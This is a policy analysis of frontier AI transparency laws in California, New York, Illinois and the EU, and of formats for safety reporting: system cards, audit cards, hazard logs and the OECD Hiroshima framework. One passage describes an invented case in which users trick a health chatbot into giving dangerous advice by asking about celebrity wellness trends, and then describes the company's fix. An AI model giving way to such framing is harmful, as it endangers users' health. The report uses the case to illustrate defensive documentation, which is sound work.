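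A company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework.

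Companies have a reason to keep the documents separate, because promises in the legally required framework are enforceable. A company that merged that framework with a more ambitious voluntary policy might turn every aspiration in the policy into a legal duty. Anthropic avoids this problem with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU splits the information further, and most of it goes to regulators and business customers. Its AI Act sets the legal duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies can also show compliance in other ways, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began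 a year later.

The Code's transparency chapter applies to nearly all providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some free and open-source models. AGORA's copy, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), allows a company to fill in the chapter's Model Documentation Form or record the same information in another way. The company must update the documentation when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market.

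The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, receives parts of this documentation on request. Companies that build products on the model receive the parts meant for them and can ask for further information they need to integrate the model or meet their own legal duties. The provider normally has 14 days to answer. The chapter requires providers to publish only contact information for such requests, though it encourages them to consider publishing more. The AI Act separately requires them to publish a summary of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office.

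The safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most powerful ones. A company that signs up to it needs a Safety and Security Framework for the company and a Model Report for each model. The Framework resembles California's but must contain more. The company must justify its tiers of acceptable risk, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It must also explain whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed.

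The AI Office gets unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of its confirmation. Updates need a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. The company must also reassess the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate or the company is not following it.

The Model Report comes closer to an integrated report than anything the state laws require. Before a model goes on the market, the company must identify and analyse the model's systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. In the Model Report, the company describes the model, documents this process and gives its reasons for proceeding. One document therefore covers everything from the evidence to the decision, but it is written for the AI Office.

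Under Measure 10.2 of the chapter, companies publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. This duty leaves more room for judgement than California's requirement to publish summaries at every release.

### New York and Illinois

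New York and Illinois use the same template as California, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states' laws have the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same seven facts and four summaries in the transparency report. Both also have a clause like California's that allows a company to publish this information in a system card or another larger document.

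New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026, signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California requires a framework that describes how a company "approaches" the ten topics, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires one that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" them. This small difference in wording could matter, so a company that wants to use one framework in both states should probably write it to New York's standard.

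In New York, large developers must send summaries of the risks of using their models internally to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. They must also file a disclosure statement giving their ownership, addresses and contacts, and renew it every two years or when the information changes. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

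Starting January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a published framework and an annual independent audit. The act sets no separate start date for the transparency report. But the report includes summaries of assessments made under the framework, so it would be odd for those summaries to be due before the framework.

The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company, and gets unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act. The audit report covers whether the company substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, any material deviations, and the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase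 of AI regulation* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit of this kind. The audit mainly checks compliance, so a company could pass even if the auditor doubted that its risk thresholds were sensible.

Illinois also requires the four summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". No other rule in the three state laws covers the technical format of the transparency report. The requirement could help researchers collect summaries from many companies, though it doesn't require companies to use the same tests or units.

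New York's penalties for large developers rise to $3 million after a first violation. The version of the Illinois bill that one chamber sent to the other used the same figures. Readers who find a gap in a company's documents generally can't sue over it. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under these laws and that California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general. California does let covered employees sue over retaliation.

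In the table below, "reasons" means the company must describe and justify its redactions. The EU fines are for breaches of the AI Act, since the Code is voluntary. The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts.

| Law | Document | Unit | Trigger | Recipient | Public or confidential | Redactions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework | Company | Standing; yearly review | Everyone | Public | Yes, with reasons | $1m per violation |
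| California | Transparency report | Model | Deployment | Everyone | Public | Yes, with reasons | $1m per violation (large developers) |
| California | Internal-use summary | Company | Every three months, or another schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential | No provision | $1m per violation |
| EU | Model Documentation | Model | Market release; updates | AI Office on request; companies building on the model | Publication encouraged | Confidentiality rules apply | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m |
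| EU | Framework | Company | Before market release; yearly assessment | AI Office | Public summary if necessary | None for the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m |
| EU | Model Report | Model | Market release; updates | AI Office | Public summary if necessary | None for the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m |
| New York | Framework | Company | Standing; yearly review | Everyone | Public | Yes, with reasons | $1m, then $3m |
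| New York | Transparency report | Model | Deployment | Everyone | Public | Yes, with reasons | $1m, then $3m (large developers) |
| New York | Internal-use summary | Company | Every three months, or another schedule | State office | Confidential | No provision | $1m, then $3m |
| New York | Disclosure statement | Company | Every two years; changes | State office | List of filers public | No provision | $1,000 a day |
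| Illinois | Framework | Company | Standing from 2028; yearly review | Everyone | Public | Yes, with reasons | $1m, then $3m |
| Illinois | Transparency report | Model | Deployment | Everyone | Public | Yes, with reasons | $1m, then $3m (large developers) |
| Illinois | Internal-use summary | Company | Every three months, or another schedule | State emergency agency | Confidential | No provision | $1m, then $3m |
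| Illinois | Audit report | Company | Yearly from 2028 | Everyone; state agency and attorney general | Public | Yes | $1m, then $3m |
| Illinois | Disclosure statement | Company | Yearly from 2027; changes | State emergency agency | List of filers public | No provision | $1,000 a day |

### Could one document satisfy all four?

A company that wanted as few documents as possible could start with its system card. If the card contained the seven facts and the four summaries, it would meet the public release requirements of California and New York. Illinois's requirements are slightly harder to meet this way, because the clause on larger documents covers the facts and summaries, but the machine-readable rule is in a separate paragraph. Since the Illinois Act doesn't define "machine-readable", a cautious company would also publish the summaries as structured data and not rely on a PDF alone.

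One framework could also cover much of what the four regimes require. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a framework might look like. METR drew mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies. But the draft is for a hypothetical developer, so it is not evidence that regulators would accept such a framework. A real company would also have to decide whether to publish the extra material the EU requires, such as the company's forecast of when it will reach the next tier of risk, or include it only in a fuller version for the AI Office.

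The state laws allow a company to put the framework and the system card in one file, but doing so is awkward. If the framework changed materially between releases, the company would have to republish a card about an older model or publish the new framework on its own. The EU deadline is also a problem for a company adopting its first Framework, because the company must confirm the text at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, while the states accept a transparency report on the day of release.

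Confidentiality rules would let a company give regulators and the public the same text if it were willing to publish everything. The exemptions for internal-use summaries limit what the public can obtain from the states, but the company can still publish the same information itself. If it redacts anything the EU requires, it needs at least two versions, because the AI Office must see the Framework and Model Reports unredacted. The company would also have to send the states a new internal-use summary every few months, whether or not it had released a model.

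Three requirements rule out a single document altogether:

- The Illinois audit report has to come from an independent third party, with the lead auditor's signature. The company can't write it, and the auditor can't finish it until there are published documents to check.
- New York and Illinois require disclosure statements in a form that the state prescribes. A link to a system card wouldn't count as a filing, even if the card contained the same details about the company.
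- All three states require reports of critical safety incidents on deadlines that don't follow the publication schedule. California allows 15 days, whereas New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The laws also do little to let compliance in one place count in another. California and New York let federal standards replace their incident-reporting rules, and Illinois has a broader provision for federal rules that also require independent audits. None of the three has a similar provision for the EU Code. A different bill in the Illinois General Assembly, however, would have let a developer with a similar safety protocol meet one of the bill's duties by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

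Merging the framework with the system card would therefore save a company at most one public document per release. The company would still have to produce the internal-use summaries, the state filings, the Illinois audit and any unredacted material the AI Office needs. Common rules may bring a bigger legal gain by standardizing what the documents contain. Three states now require the same seven facts and four summaries, a small shared core, although each company still chooses its own tests and thresholds.

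Regulators could make it more or less practical to combine documents, even without new legislation. New York's office can prescribe the form of its disclosure statement, and the RAISE Act has a section on rulemaking. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Its recommendations need not address how detailed a summary should be or whether a framework can be a chapter of a system card.

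## What are the arguments for one report, for several, and for a shared core?

The law leaves most of the choice to companies, so the case for any format depends on how well it serves readers and how much work it takes to keep accurate. People who propose formats have mostly argued from surveys of existing documents and experience in other industries.

### The case for one report

The argument for a single report has four premises:

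1. A reader can follow a claim from a test result to a judgement about risk and then to a decision.
2. Missing information is easier to notice.
3. Readers always know where to look.
4. The company can meet overlapping legal duties with one text.

If all four hold, a company should publish its capability, risk and governance information together.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a close reading of eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, gives some support to the premise about following a claim. Samadi argues that to check a safety claim, a reader needs to know which version of the model the company tested, what the test measured and how, which threshold made the result important, what safeguards followed, how much risk remained, and who approved the release. Meta's Safety & Preparedness Report for Muse Spark puts much of this in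 one document. Meta reported that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology had probably reached its high-risk category before safeguards, then argued that the safeguards reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level for its Meta AI product. Readers need both findings, because the first alone would make the product seem more dangerous than Meta claimed, and the second alone wouldn't show how much depended on the safeguards.

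The same comparison suggests that companies can make their reasoning easy or hard to follow in either format, which is the best objection to a single report. Samadi rates the Muse Spark report and Anthropic's 124-page system card for Claude 4 as the strongest documents, and the system card relies on thresholds set out in a separate policy. Google DeepMind's model card, safety report and methodology supplement for Gemini 3 Pro also make a strong case when read together. But these are one person's judgements of only eight documents, published on a personal website.

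Advocates of one report could reply that merging documents makes inconsistencies easier to notice. An editor working on Anthropic's policy and system card as chapters of one report would probably have caught the mismatch over the label "CB-2". But Anthropic made its account of risk more integrated by publishing an additional type of document, the Risk Report, rather than by merging existing ones. In February 2026, it acknowledged that these reports would share a lot of content with its system cards, and justified them by the extra structure and process they would bring to its overall assessment of risk.

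*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest proposal for handling omissions. Developers would keep a field in the report even when they decline to fill it in, and would explain why if they can. A developer may withhold something because it is expensive to produce, creates legal liability or would help competitors, but readers can see that it is missing. With separate documents, a reader who can't find something in the system card has to check the policy, the risk report and the company's website before concluding that the developer left it out.

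A gap in a report is easy to see only if there is a list of what the report should cover. A company that chooses its own topics can leave out an awkward one, and the report will still look complete. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems and found that none explicitly stated what would make its findings out of date. Without a checklist, few readers of any one of those reports would have noticed the omission. Advocates of a single report can accept this and also ask for a list of topics set by someone outside the company. The list would expose gaps in any format, but a single report would still save readers from searching several documents.

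Developers can give readers a predictable place to look without merging documents. Bommasani and colleagues want the information centralized in both a document and a page on the developer's website, so a good index page provides part of the benefit. Models also reach users through other companies' sites. Meta distributed Llama 2 through GitHub, Microsoft Azure and Hugging Face, among others, and Bommasani and colleagues want the report to be available in all such places, which creates more copies to keep current. They suggest that governments could also collect every developer's reports in one database. The advantage of a single document over an index page is that it stays whole when somebody downloads, emails or archives it.

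Bommasani and colleagues examined how far legal duties overlap by comparing their list of 100 items of information with six government policies and voluntary codes as of February 2024. At least one policy covered 43 of the items. The EU AI Act covered 30, and a US executive order, since repealed, covered five. Twelve of the AI Act's requirements appeared in no other policy. The researchers concluded that a well-designed report could reduce duplicated work, but they did not estimate what it would cost to produce.

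Those counts predate the nearly identical state laws, so the overlap is probably larger now. GovAI also considered the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what California expects in summaries of catastrophic risk and what the EU expects under its Code. But two laws can cover the same topic and require different judgements. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, while California's legal threshold is far lower. A report covering both the policy and the law would have to assess two kinds of risk under the same name. The company could still write up its evidence once and assess it against each definition, which would save work even if it published the assessments separately.

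### How much depends on putting everything in one place?

Bommasani and colleagues based their proposal on six principles. They took three (centralisation, structure and contextualisation) from what social media companies' transparency reports already did reasonably well, and the other three from what those reports generally lacked.

| Principle | What it asks for | Does it need a single document? |
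|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | One predictable place for the information | A document or a web page will do |
| Structure | Set sections that answer specific questions | No |
| Contextualisation | Enough explanation for readers with different expertise | No |
| Independent specification | Someone other than the company decides what to include | No |
| Standardisation | Every company reports the same items in the same form | No |
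| Methodologies | An account of how the company produced each figure | No |

A document can be structured without being standardised. Llama 2's model card used most of the main headings from Mitchell and colleagues' template but left several of the more detailed questions unanswered. A standard form may also lack independent specification. If companies agreed on the form among themselves, they could leave out whatever embarrassed all of them. Bommasani and colleagues address both problems by taking their 100 items from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project that scores developers' openness. The items cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release.

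Their example for methodologies is Google's published comparison of its Gemini model with GPT-4 on MMLU, a common test of knowledge. Google had prompted Gemini with a more elaborate method, which included getting it to reason step by step, so the scores were not directly comparable. The scores were already side by side, but readers needed an explanation of the prompting to interpret them. Even running MMLU with different software can change which model scores higher.

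Less technical figures need context too. If a developer reports only how many violations of its usage policy it detected, readers can't tell how many occurred. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers estimate the total by checking a random sample of use, as social media companies do with posts. The estimate would be equally useful in a system card, a risk report or a combined document.

Most of the benefit for comparing companies seems to come from the five principles other than centralisation. A company that followed only those five would publish several documents, but an outside body would have chosen the contents, and every figure would come with a definition and a method. Readers would spend longer searching, but they could compare the company with its competitors. If the company followed only centralisation, readers would quickly find a long document but struggle to compare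 it with anything, because the company would have chosen every topic and measure itself.

Centralisation matters more to a reader who wants to trace one company's decision, because each extra document makes the decision harder to follow. The proposal by Bommasani and colleagues is less helpful for this purpose because it consists of targeted questions, which suit facts better than a long argument about whether to release a model. They also did not measure how much each principle contributes. They compiled sample entries from nine developers because most developers disclosed less than half of the items. Even this composite had nothing for 18 of the 100 items because no major developer was transparent about them, so rearranging the documents would not have filled those gaps.

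### The case for separate documents

This case has five premises:

1. A model and a company are different things to describe.
2. Facts about them change at different times.
3. Readers need different amounts of detail.
4. Sensitive material needs its own redactions.
5. A safety policy stays focused if the company deals with legal duties elsewhere.

The conclusion is that each kind of information should have its own document, with references to the others.

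A full report on every model would repeat company information that rarely changes from one model to the next, such as who approves a risk assessment. Risks can also be similar enough across models to assess together. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models as a group in its Risk Reports, provided it can justify the grouping. It also suggests that any developer might write a single analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release.

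The danger is that the company's assessment may not fit a particular model. A low rating for a whole group may hide one model that differs from the rest, or a new model may arrive after the assessment. Anthropic's February policy partly addressed the second problem by promising an extra analysis of significantly more capable models "in our System Card or elsewhere". This closes the gap in the analysis, but readers may not know where to find it. Naming one place for such updates would be an easy improvement.

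The strongest argument for separate documents is probably that their contents change at different times. In 2026, Anthropic frequently revised its main policy and also updated a separate policy on how staff can report suspected violations. Employees received the new version of that separate policy in February and the public in March. Test results can go out of date without any change in policy. Staufer and colleagues list further training, changes to a system's components and new uses as events that could make an evaluation obsolete. Bommasani and colleagues point out that US public companies file annual and quarterly financial reports and use a different form for sudden events such as a bankruptcy.

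When developers update documents separately, cross-references can become outdated, so a link in a system card may lead readers to a threshold that has changed since the card was published, with no warning that it changed. Dated versions and a record of changes solve much of this problem if the card also identifies which version it used. A single report can also become outdated, but its chapters all have the same date.

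Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including people who design, run and study evaluations. They found that other evaluators use evaluation reports more than policymakers do. Policymakers have less time and technical knowledge, and often read the reports only at a high level. Four of the experts thought it would be valuable to set priorities for each group of readers. This fits the case for separate documents, although ten interviews with specialists can't show what policymakers would do with a better summary.

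A short document for busy readers may be the only one most people see. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but the definitions and reasoning are in the separate safety report. The methodology supplement adds that some scores for competitors' models came from the competitors themselves. Samadi worries that the card will circulate without the other two documents and make the public case look weaker than it is.

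Two documents about the same models can give different amounts of context about evaluations. Staufer and colleagues scored this context from zero to two, and Meta's paper on Llama 3 averaged 1.11 while its model card averaged 0.78. The paper scored higher on limitations, methods and the evaluators' identity. A combined report wouldn't necessarily fix this, because journalists and policymakers may read only its executive summary. Whether the short text is a model card or an executive summary, it has to include the most important caveats.

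The need for redaction is a weaker reason to separate the documents. A company might be able to publish its policy in full while withholding parts of its biological testing, and separate documents keep the sensitive part from delaying the rest. But Anthropic already handles this by producing one Risk Report in several versions, and Staufer and colleagues call redaction a simple method with plenty of precedent. Defenders of separate documents could answer that redactions do more damage to a connected argument, since removing one test result may leave the conclusion unsupported.

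But separate documents can make it harder to see that information has been withheld. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, which contain much of the evidence behind a release. Samadi notes that OpenAI doesn't generally publish these in full. Readers of the system card see no redactions that would indicate how much is missing.

The remaining premise is about focus. In the introduction to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gives focus as its reason for handling other legal requirements separately. A shorter policy is easier to read and apply. It also gives the company more room to choose what to emphasise. GovAI observed that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explaining why. It guessed that Anthropic no longer thought these risks likely to lead to catastrophic harm.

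Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers those dangers. But when specialists have to guess why a topic disappeared, an ordinary reader is unlikely to know whether the company moved it, downgraded it or stopped working on it. Anthropic could have kept the policy short and added a sentence on where each topic had gone.

### An invented example

The number of publications depends on the format, as a hypothetical example shows. A company starts the year with a safety policy and a risk assessment covering the whole company. It deploys six models, then revises the risk assessment twice and the policy once.

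| Format | Publications during the year | What a reader needs to judge one model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full report per model | 6 reports, then up to 18 revisions | One report | The same changes in six places |
| Separate documents | 9 | Three kinds of document | Matching the versions |
| One half-yearly company report | 2 | One report | A new model may wait up to six months for coverage |

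With a full report for each model, every report contains the policy and the risk assessment. Each of the three later changes could therefore require revising all six reports, for up to 18 revisions. Fewer would be needed if a change concerned only some of the models or came before the last model launched. The company could instead leave each report unrevised as a dated record of what it believed at release, but readers would then need to look elsewhere for the company's current view.

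With separate documents, the company publishes nine documents, made up of six system cards, two revised risk assessments and one revised policy. To judge any one model, a reader needs its card, the risk assessment and the policy, and has to work out which versions belong together.

The half-yearly report keeps the number of publications low, but a model released the day after one would wait almost six months to be covered. The company could fill that gap with a short risk analysis at each release, much as Anthropic does for significantly more capable models. If all six models needed one, the total would rise to eight publications, almost as many as with separate documents, and readers would again have to combine an old report with newer amendments.

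A one-line correction and a 200-page rewrite count the same here, so these counts don't measure the company's workload. They also don't show whether readers understand the documents. But they show that the best format depends on what changes most often. Full reports are less of a disadvantage for a company that releases many models and seldom revises its policy than for one that rewrites its policy every few weeks.

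### The case for a shared core

Supporters of a shared core can accept much of both arguments. They would standardise a small part of the disclosure and leave the rest to the companies. Readers want some of the same facts from every company, so those facts should go in fixed fields. The longer explanations differ between companies and change at different times, so they can stay in separate documents. If the fields link to the right passages in those documents, readers can easily compare companies and find the evidence.

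Audit cards are a proposal for the part of such a core that deals with testing. Staufer and colleagues drew on 25 earlier papers to decide what readers need to know about an evaluation. Whoever reports one should justify the choices behind it, state its assumptions and admit its limitations. An audit card also has six features:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the result will be out of date
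- how they did it and how to interpret the scores
- what access to the model, time, money and computing power they had
- how the company chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how others can send corrections

Under the audit card proposal, companies can add an audit card's information to existing reports, for instance as sections of a model card or system card, instead of publishing a separate document. A company that publishes several documents could therefore adopt the fields without changing how it divides its disclosures.

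Fixed fields might fill gaps found in 20 reports published between October 2023 and February 2025. On a scale from zero to two, the reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the selection and payment of evaluators. Existing rules did little to fill these gaps, with only two of 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks calling for information about access. Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 overall, so readers couldn't rely on consistent detail even from one company.

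Critics can object that companies will fill in every field and reveal very little. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, a report could earn full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed the evaluation and explaining why, because they measured how thoroughly reports described the work and didn't judge its quality. They also concede that outsiders may be unable to verify the answers and that small organisations may find the extra reporting burdensome. Supporters can reply that a plain "no independent review" gives critics something to act on. At present, critics often can't tell whether a review took place.

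The same field in a shared core may mean different things at different companies. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers described their data pipelines so differently that answers about human labour might not be comparable. Risk categories also differ, and Samadi warns against treating OpenAI's autonomy category, Google's machine-learning research category and Meta's loss of control category as equivalent. A core could avoid false comparisons by first standardising simple things, such as the version tested, the date, the evaluator's access and the threshold applied. Risk ratings could stay in each company's own terms, with a link to the definition. This would make the core less ambitious, because many readers most want to compare the ratings.

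In 2025, Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat proposed the Hazard-Aware System Card, which the developer updates whenever the system changes. The card must describe the system, log its known hazards, and list the security and safety problems fixed in the current version. For each hazard, the log gives the safeguards against it, the probability that it will occur for a given input, and an identifier so that people can follow it from discovery to repair. Other details, such as the hosting platform, are optional.

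In one paper's invented scenario, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company labels the hazard ASH-2025-0142, strengthens a safeguard, and instructs the chatbot to refer such questions to medical professionals. Version 1.3 of the card lists the hazard, both changes and the sections they affect, so a reader can see in one place what went wrong and what the company did about it. The entry also links to an incident report, but the link is internal, so outsiders would have to trust the company's summary.

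The paper addresses three likely objections. First, developers may fear losing trade secrets, but according to the paper, basic model designs are already widely known and the optional parts can wait. Second, disclosure could help attackers, so the paper proposes publishing hazards in general terms and sharing the precise methods of exploitation only through trusted channels. Third, constant updates take work, which the paper proposes to reduce by generating the card automatically in a machine-readable form. Automation should work well for version numbers and lists of safeguards, but a person still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and explain why.

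Another weakness of the identifiers is that no central body assigns them, so Sidhpurwala and colleagues would let each company assign its own for now. They admit that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion about what a hazard affects, but consider it better than having no identifiers. Until companies share a registry, the system would be more useful for following one product over time than for comparing products.

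Someone also has to choose the fields for a shared core. Companies might leave out awkward topics, and legislators might settle on something like the seven basic facts in the three state laws, which include no test results. Bommasani and colleagues propose 100 items, which would cover much more but take companies more work and be harder for readers to scan. There is no obvious right number, and the proposals give little help in choosing one because none includes a test of a shorter list against a longer one.

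A shared core also needs rules for its links. The imaginary company could put a one-page core at the front of each of its six system cards and still publish only nine documents. But the two new risk assessments and the new policy could then require up to 18 corrected links. A link that always opens the latest version would avoid the corrections, but someone reading an old card would find a risk assessment written after the release and might mistake it for the one the company used when deciding to release. The core should therefore link to both the version in force at release and the current one.

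## Who has adopted integrated reporting voluntarily?

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that regularly publishes a company-wide report connecting its models' capabilities and risks with its decisions. Many more companies have joined two voluntary disclosure schemes, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In both, outsiders write the questions and each company's answers appear in one place, but neither requires a company to explain how particular test results led to a particular release. Participation is therefore better evidence that companies will answer a shared set of questions than that they support integrated reports.

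### How the Hiroshima framework grew

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That October, G7 leaders agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include identifying risks, reporting publicly and labelling AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who was following the code. In the summer of 2024, the OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group.

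The Reporting Framework opened on February 7, 2025. The OECD based its questions on the code's 11 actions, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk evaluation, security, transparency, governance, the labelling of AI content, safety research and benefits to society. Most were open-ended, and the OECD set no page limit. Each organisation could choose to write about one model, the whole company or a mixture.

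Nineteen organisations filed in time for the first publication in April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, alongside Japanese telecommunications companies, small consultancies and a preparatory school in South Korea. The number of participants grew slowly over the next year.

| Date | Reports published so far |
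|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 |
| September 2025 | 20 |
| Late November 2025 | 24 |
| May 2026 | 25 |
| End of November 2026 | 60, from 44 organisations |

The last figure is a count of the rows in the OECD's public table of reports, and it includes second reports from organisations that had already filed. The OECD published nothing new between December 29, 2025, and October 2, 2026, then posted 31 reports on a single day.

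The OECD published its own analysis of the reports in September 2025. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) presents preliminary insights from the 20 organisations that had filed by then. In a summary, the OECD (2025) wrote that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The analysis does not cover Amazon, which filed at the end of October.

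These findings rest on self-reports from 20 organisations that chose to take part. The OECD saw in them a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency, but they can't show what the rest of the industry was doing. The reports were also hard to compare. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that they varied widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured questionnaire. According to CAIDP, G7 ministers asked the OECD in December 2025 to make the published reports easier to understand.

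### Pledges and reports since version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on May 28, 2026. To attract more small and medium-sized companies, it replaced many open questions with tick boxes and marked which questions suited model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI. At the launch, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete a report in the new format.

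Six months later, about 20 of the some 55 organisations on the pledge list had a 2026 report in the public table. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI had pledged but had no 2026 report. Two Japanese companies, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had filed in 2025 and pledged to file again, but hadn't done so. Anthropic, which wasn't on the list, filed a new report. A pledge is therefore a poor guide to who reports, and the figure of "more than 50" shouldn't be added to the number of reports.

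Organisations had to file by September 1, 2026, to be included in the OECD's next analysis. The batch of 31 reports came out a month later, and four more followed in November. The OECD does not appear to have published the analysis by the end of November.

Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 seem to have filed again in 2026, including most of the large American developers. That is a respectable rate for a scheme that only invites annual updates. Another 19 organisations filed for the first time. Ten of these are French, whereas none of the 2025 filers was, and the French G7 presidency and the Paris launch probably contributed. Most of the newcomers, such as the Paris transport operator RATP, are not known for building frontier models, so frontier developers account for little of the rise from 25 reports to 60.

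| Developer | Report in 2025 | Length in 2025 | On the 2026 pledge list | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 10 pages | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | 28 pages | Unclear | Probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | 60 pages | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | 30 pages | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | 23 pages | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | – | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | – | No | No |
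| xAI | No | – | No | No |

The leading Chinese developers are missing too, but they may not have been eligible. When the framework began, it was open only to organisations based in countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that had formally adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

### What the filings contain

The 2025 reports from Anthropic and OpenAI both fall well short of an integrated report, in different ways.

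Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub in 36 of its 39 answers, usually naming the relevant section and adding nothing else. The other three answers are a bare "yes" to a question about incident reports, a short account of staff training, and a paragraph on how users learn that they are talking to an AI. The report contains no model test results. For those, Anthropic pointed to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its flagship model at the time.

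The filing was quick to read and presumably quick to write, and readers who followed its directions in April 2025 would have found a good deal of information. But Anthropic has since updated the Hub and rewritten the safety policy that several answers depend on. The same directions now lead to different text, so the filing is not much use as a record of what Anthropic told the public in 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains much more in its own pages, including a lot about governance. OpenAI explained the High and Critical levels in its Preparedness Framework, how it tests models before release, and who reviews the results. It also disclosed that some launches went to a Deployment Safety Board that it had set up with Microsoft.

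Individual models appear in the filing mainly as illustrations. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had probed GPT-4o before its launch, but it linked to the system card for their findings. The filing links to 12 system cards and addenda in all, going back to the one for the image generator DALL·E 2.

The OECD came close to asking for an integrated report in one question, about how testing measures "inform actions to address identified risks". Anthropic referred readers to its Hub. OpenAI replied that test findings often led it to retrain a model, refine its instructions or add safeguards to a product, and that it set priorities according to impact, feasibility and its risk thresholds. This procedure is sensible, but OpenAI didn't give an example of a model that it had changed or held back because of a test, so an outsider couldn't use the answer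 to check any actual decision.

These two reports are fairly typical of large developers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, reviews the 24 reports available by late November 2025. It classes 13 as company-wide, ten as a mixture of company policy and documentation on specific models, and only one as mainly about specific models. Many organisations described red-teaming (testing by people who play attackers) and safety evaluations, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores that would show how well these worked. Most also did not clearly distinguish measures they had adopted from those they were planning or trying out.

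Bogen and colleagues found that companies under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detailed answers than they could have, relying instead on their own policies and system cards. Smaller organisations, which had fewer existing documents to link to, tended to answer directly. The scheme's single form therefore collected less information from the companies that outsiders most want to know about.

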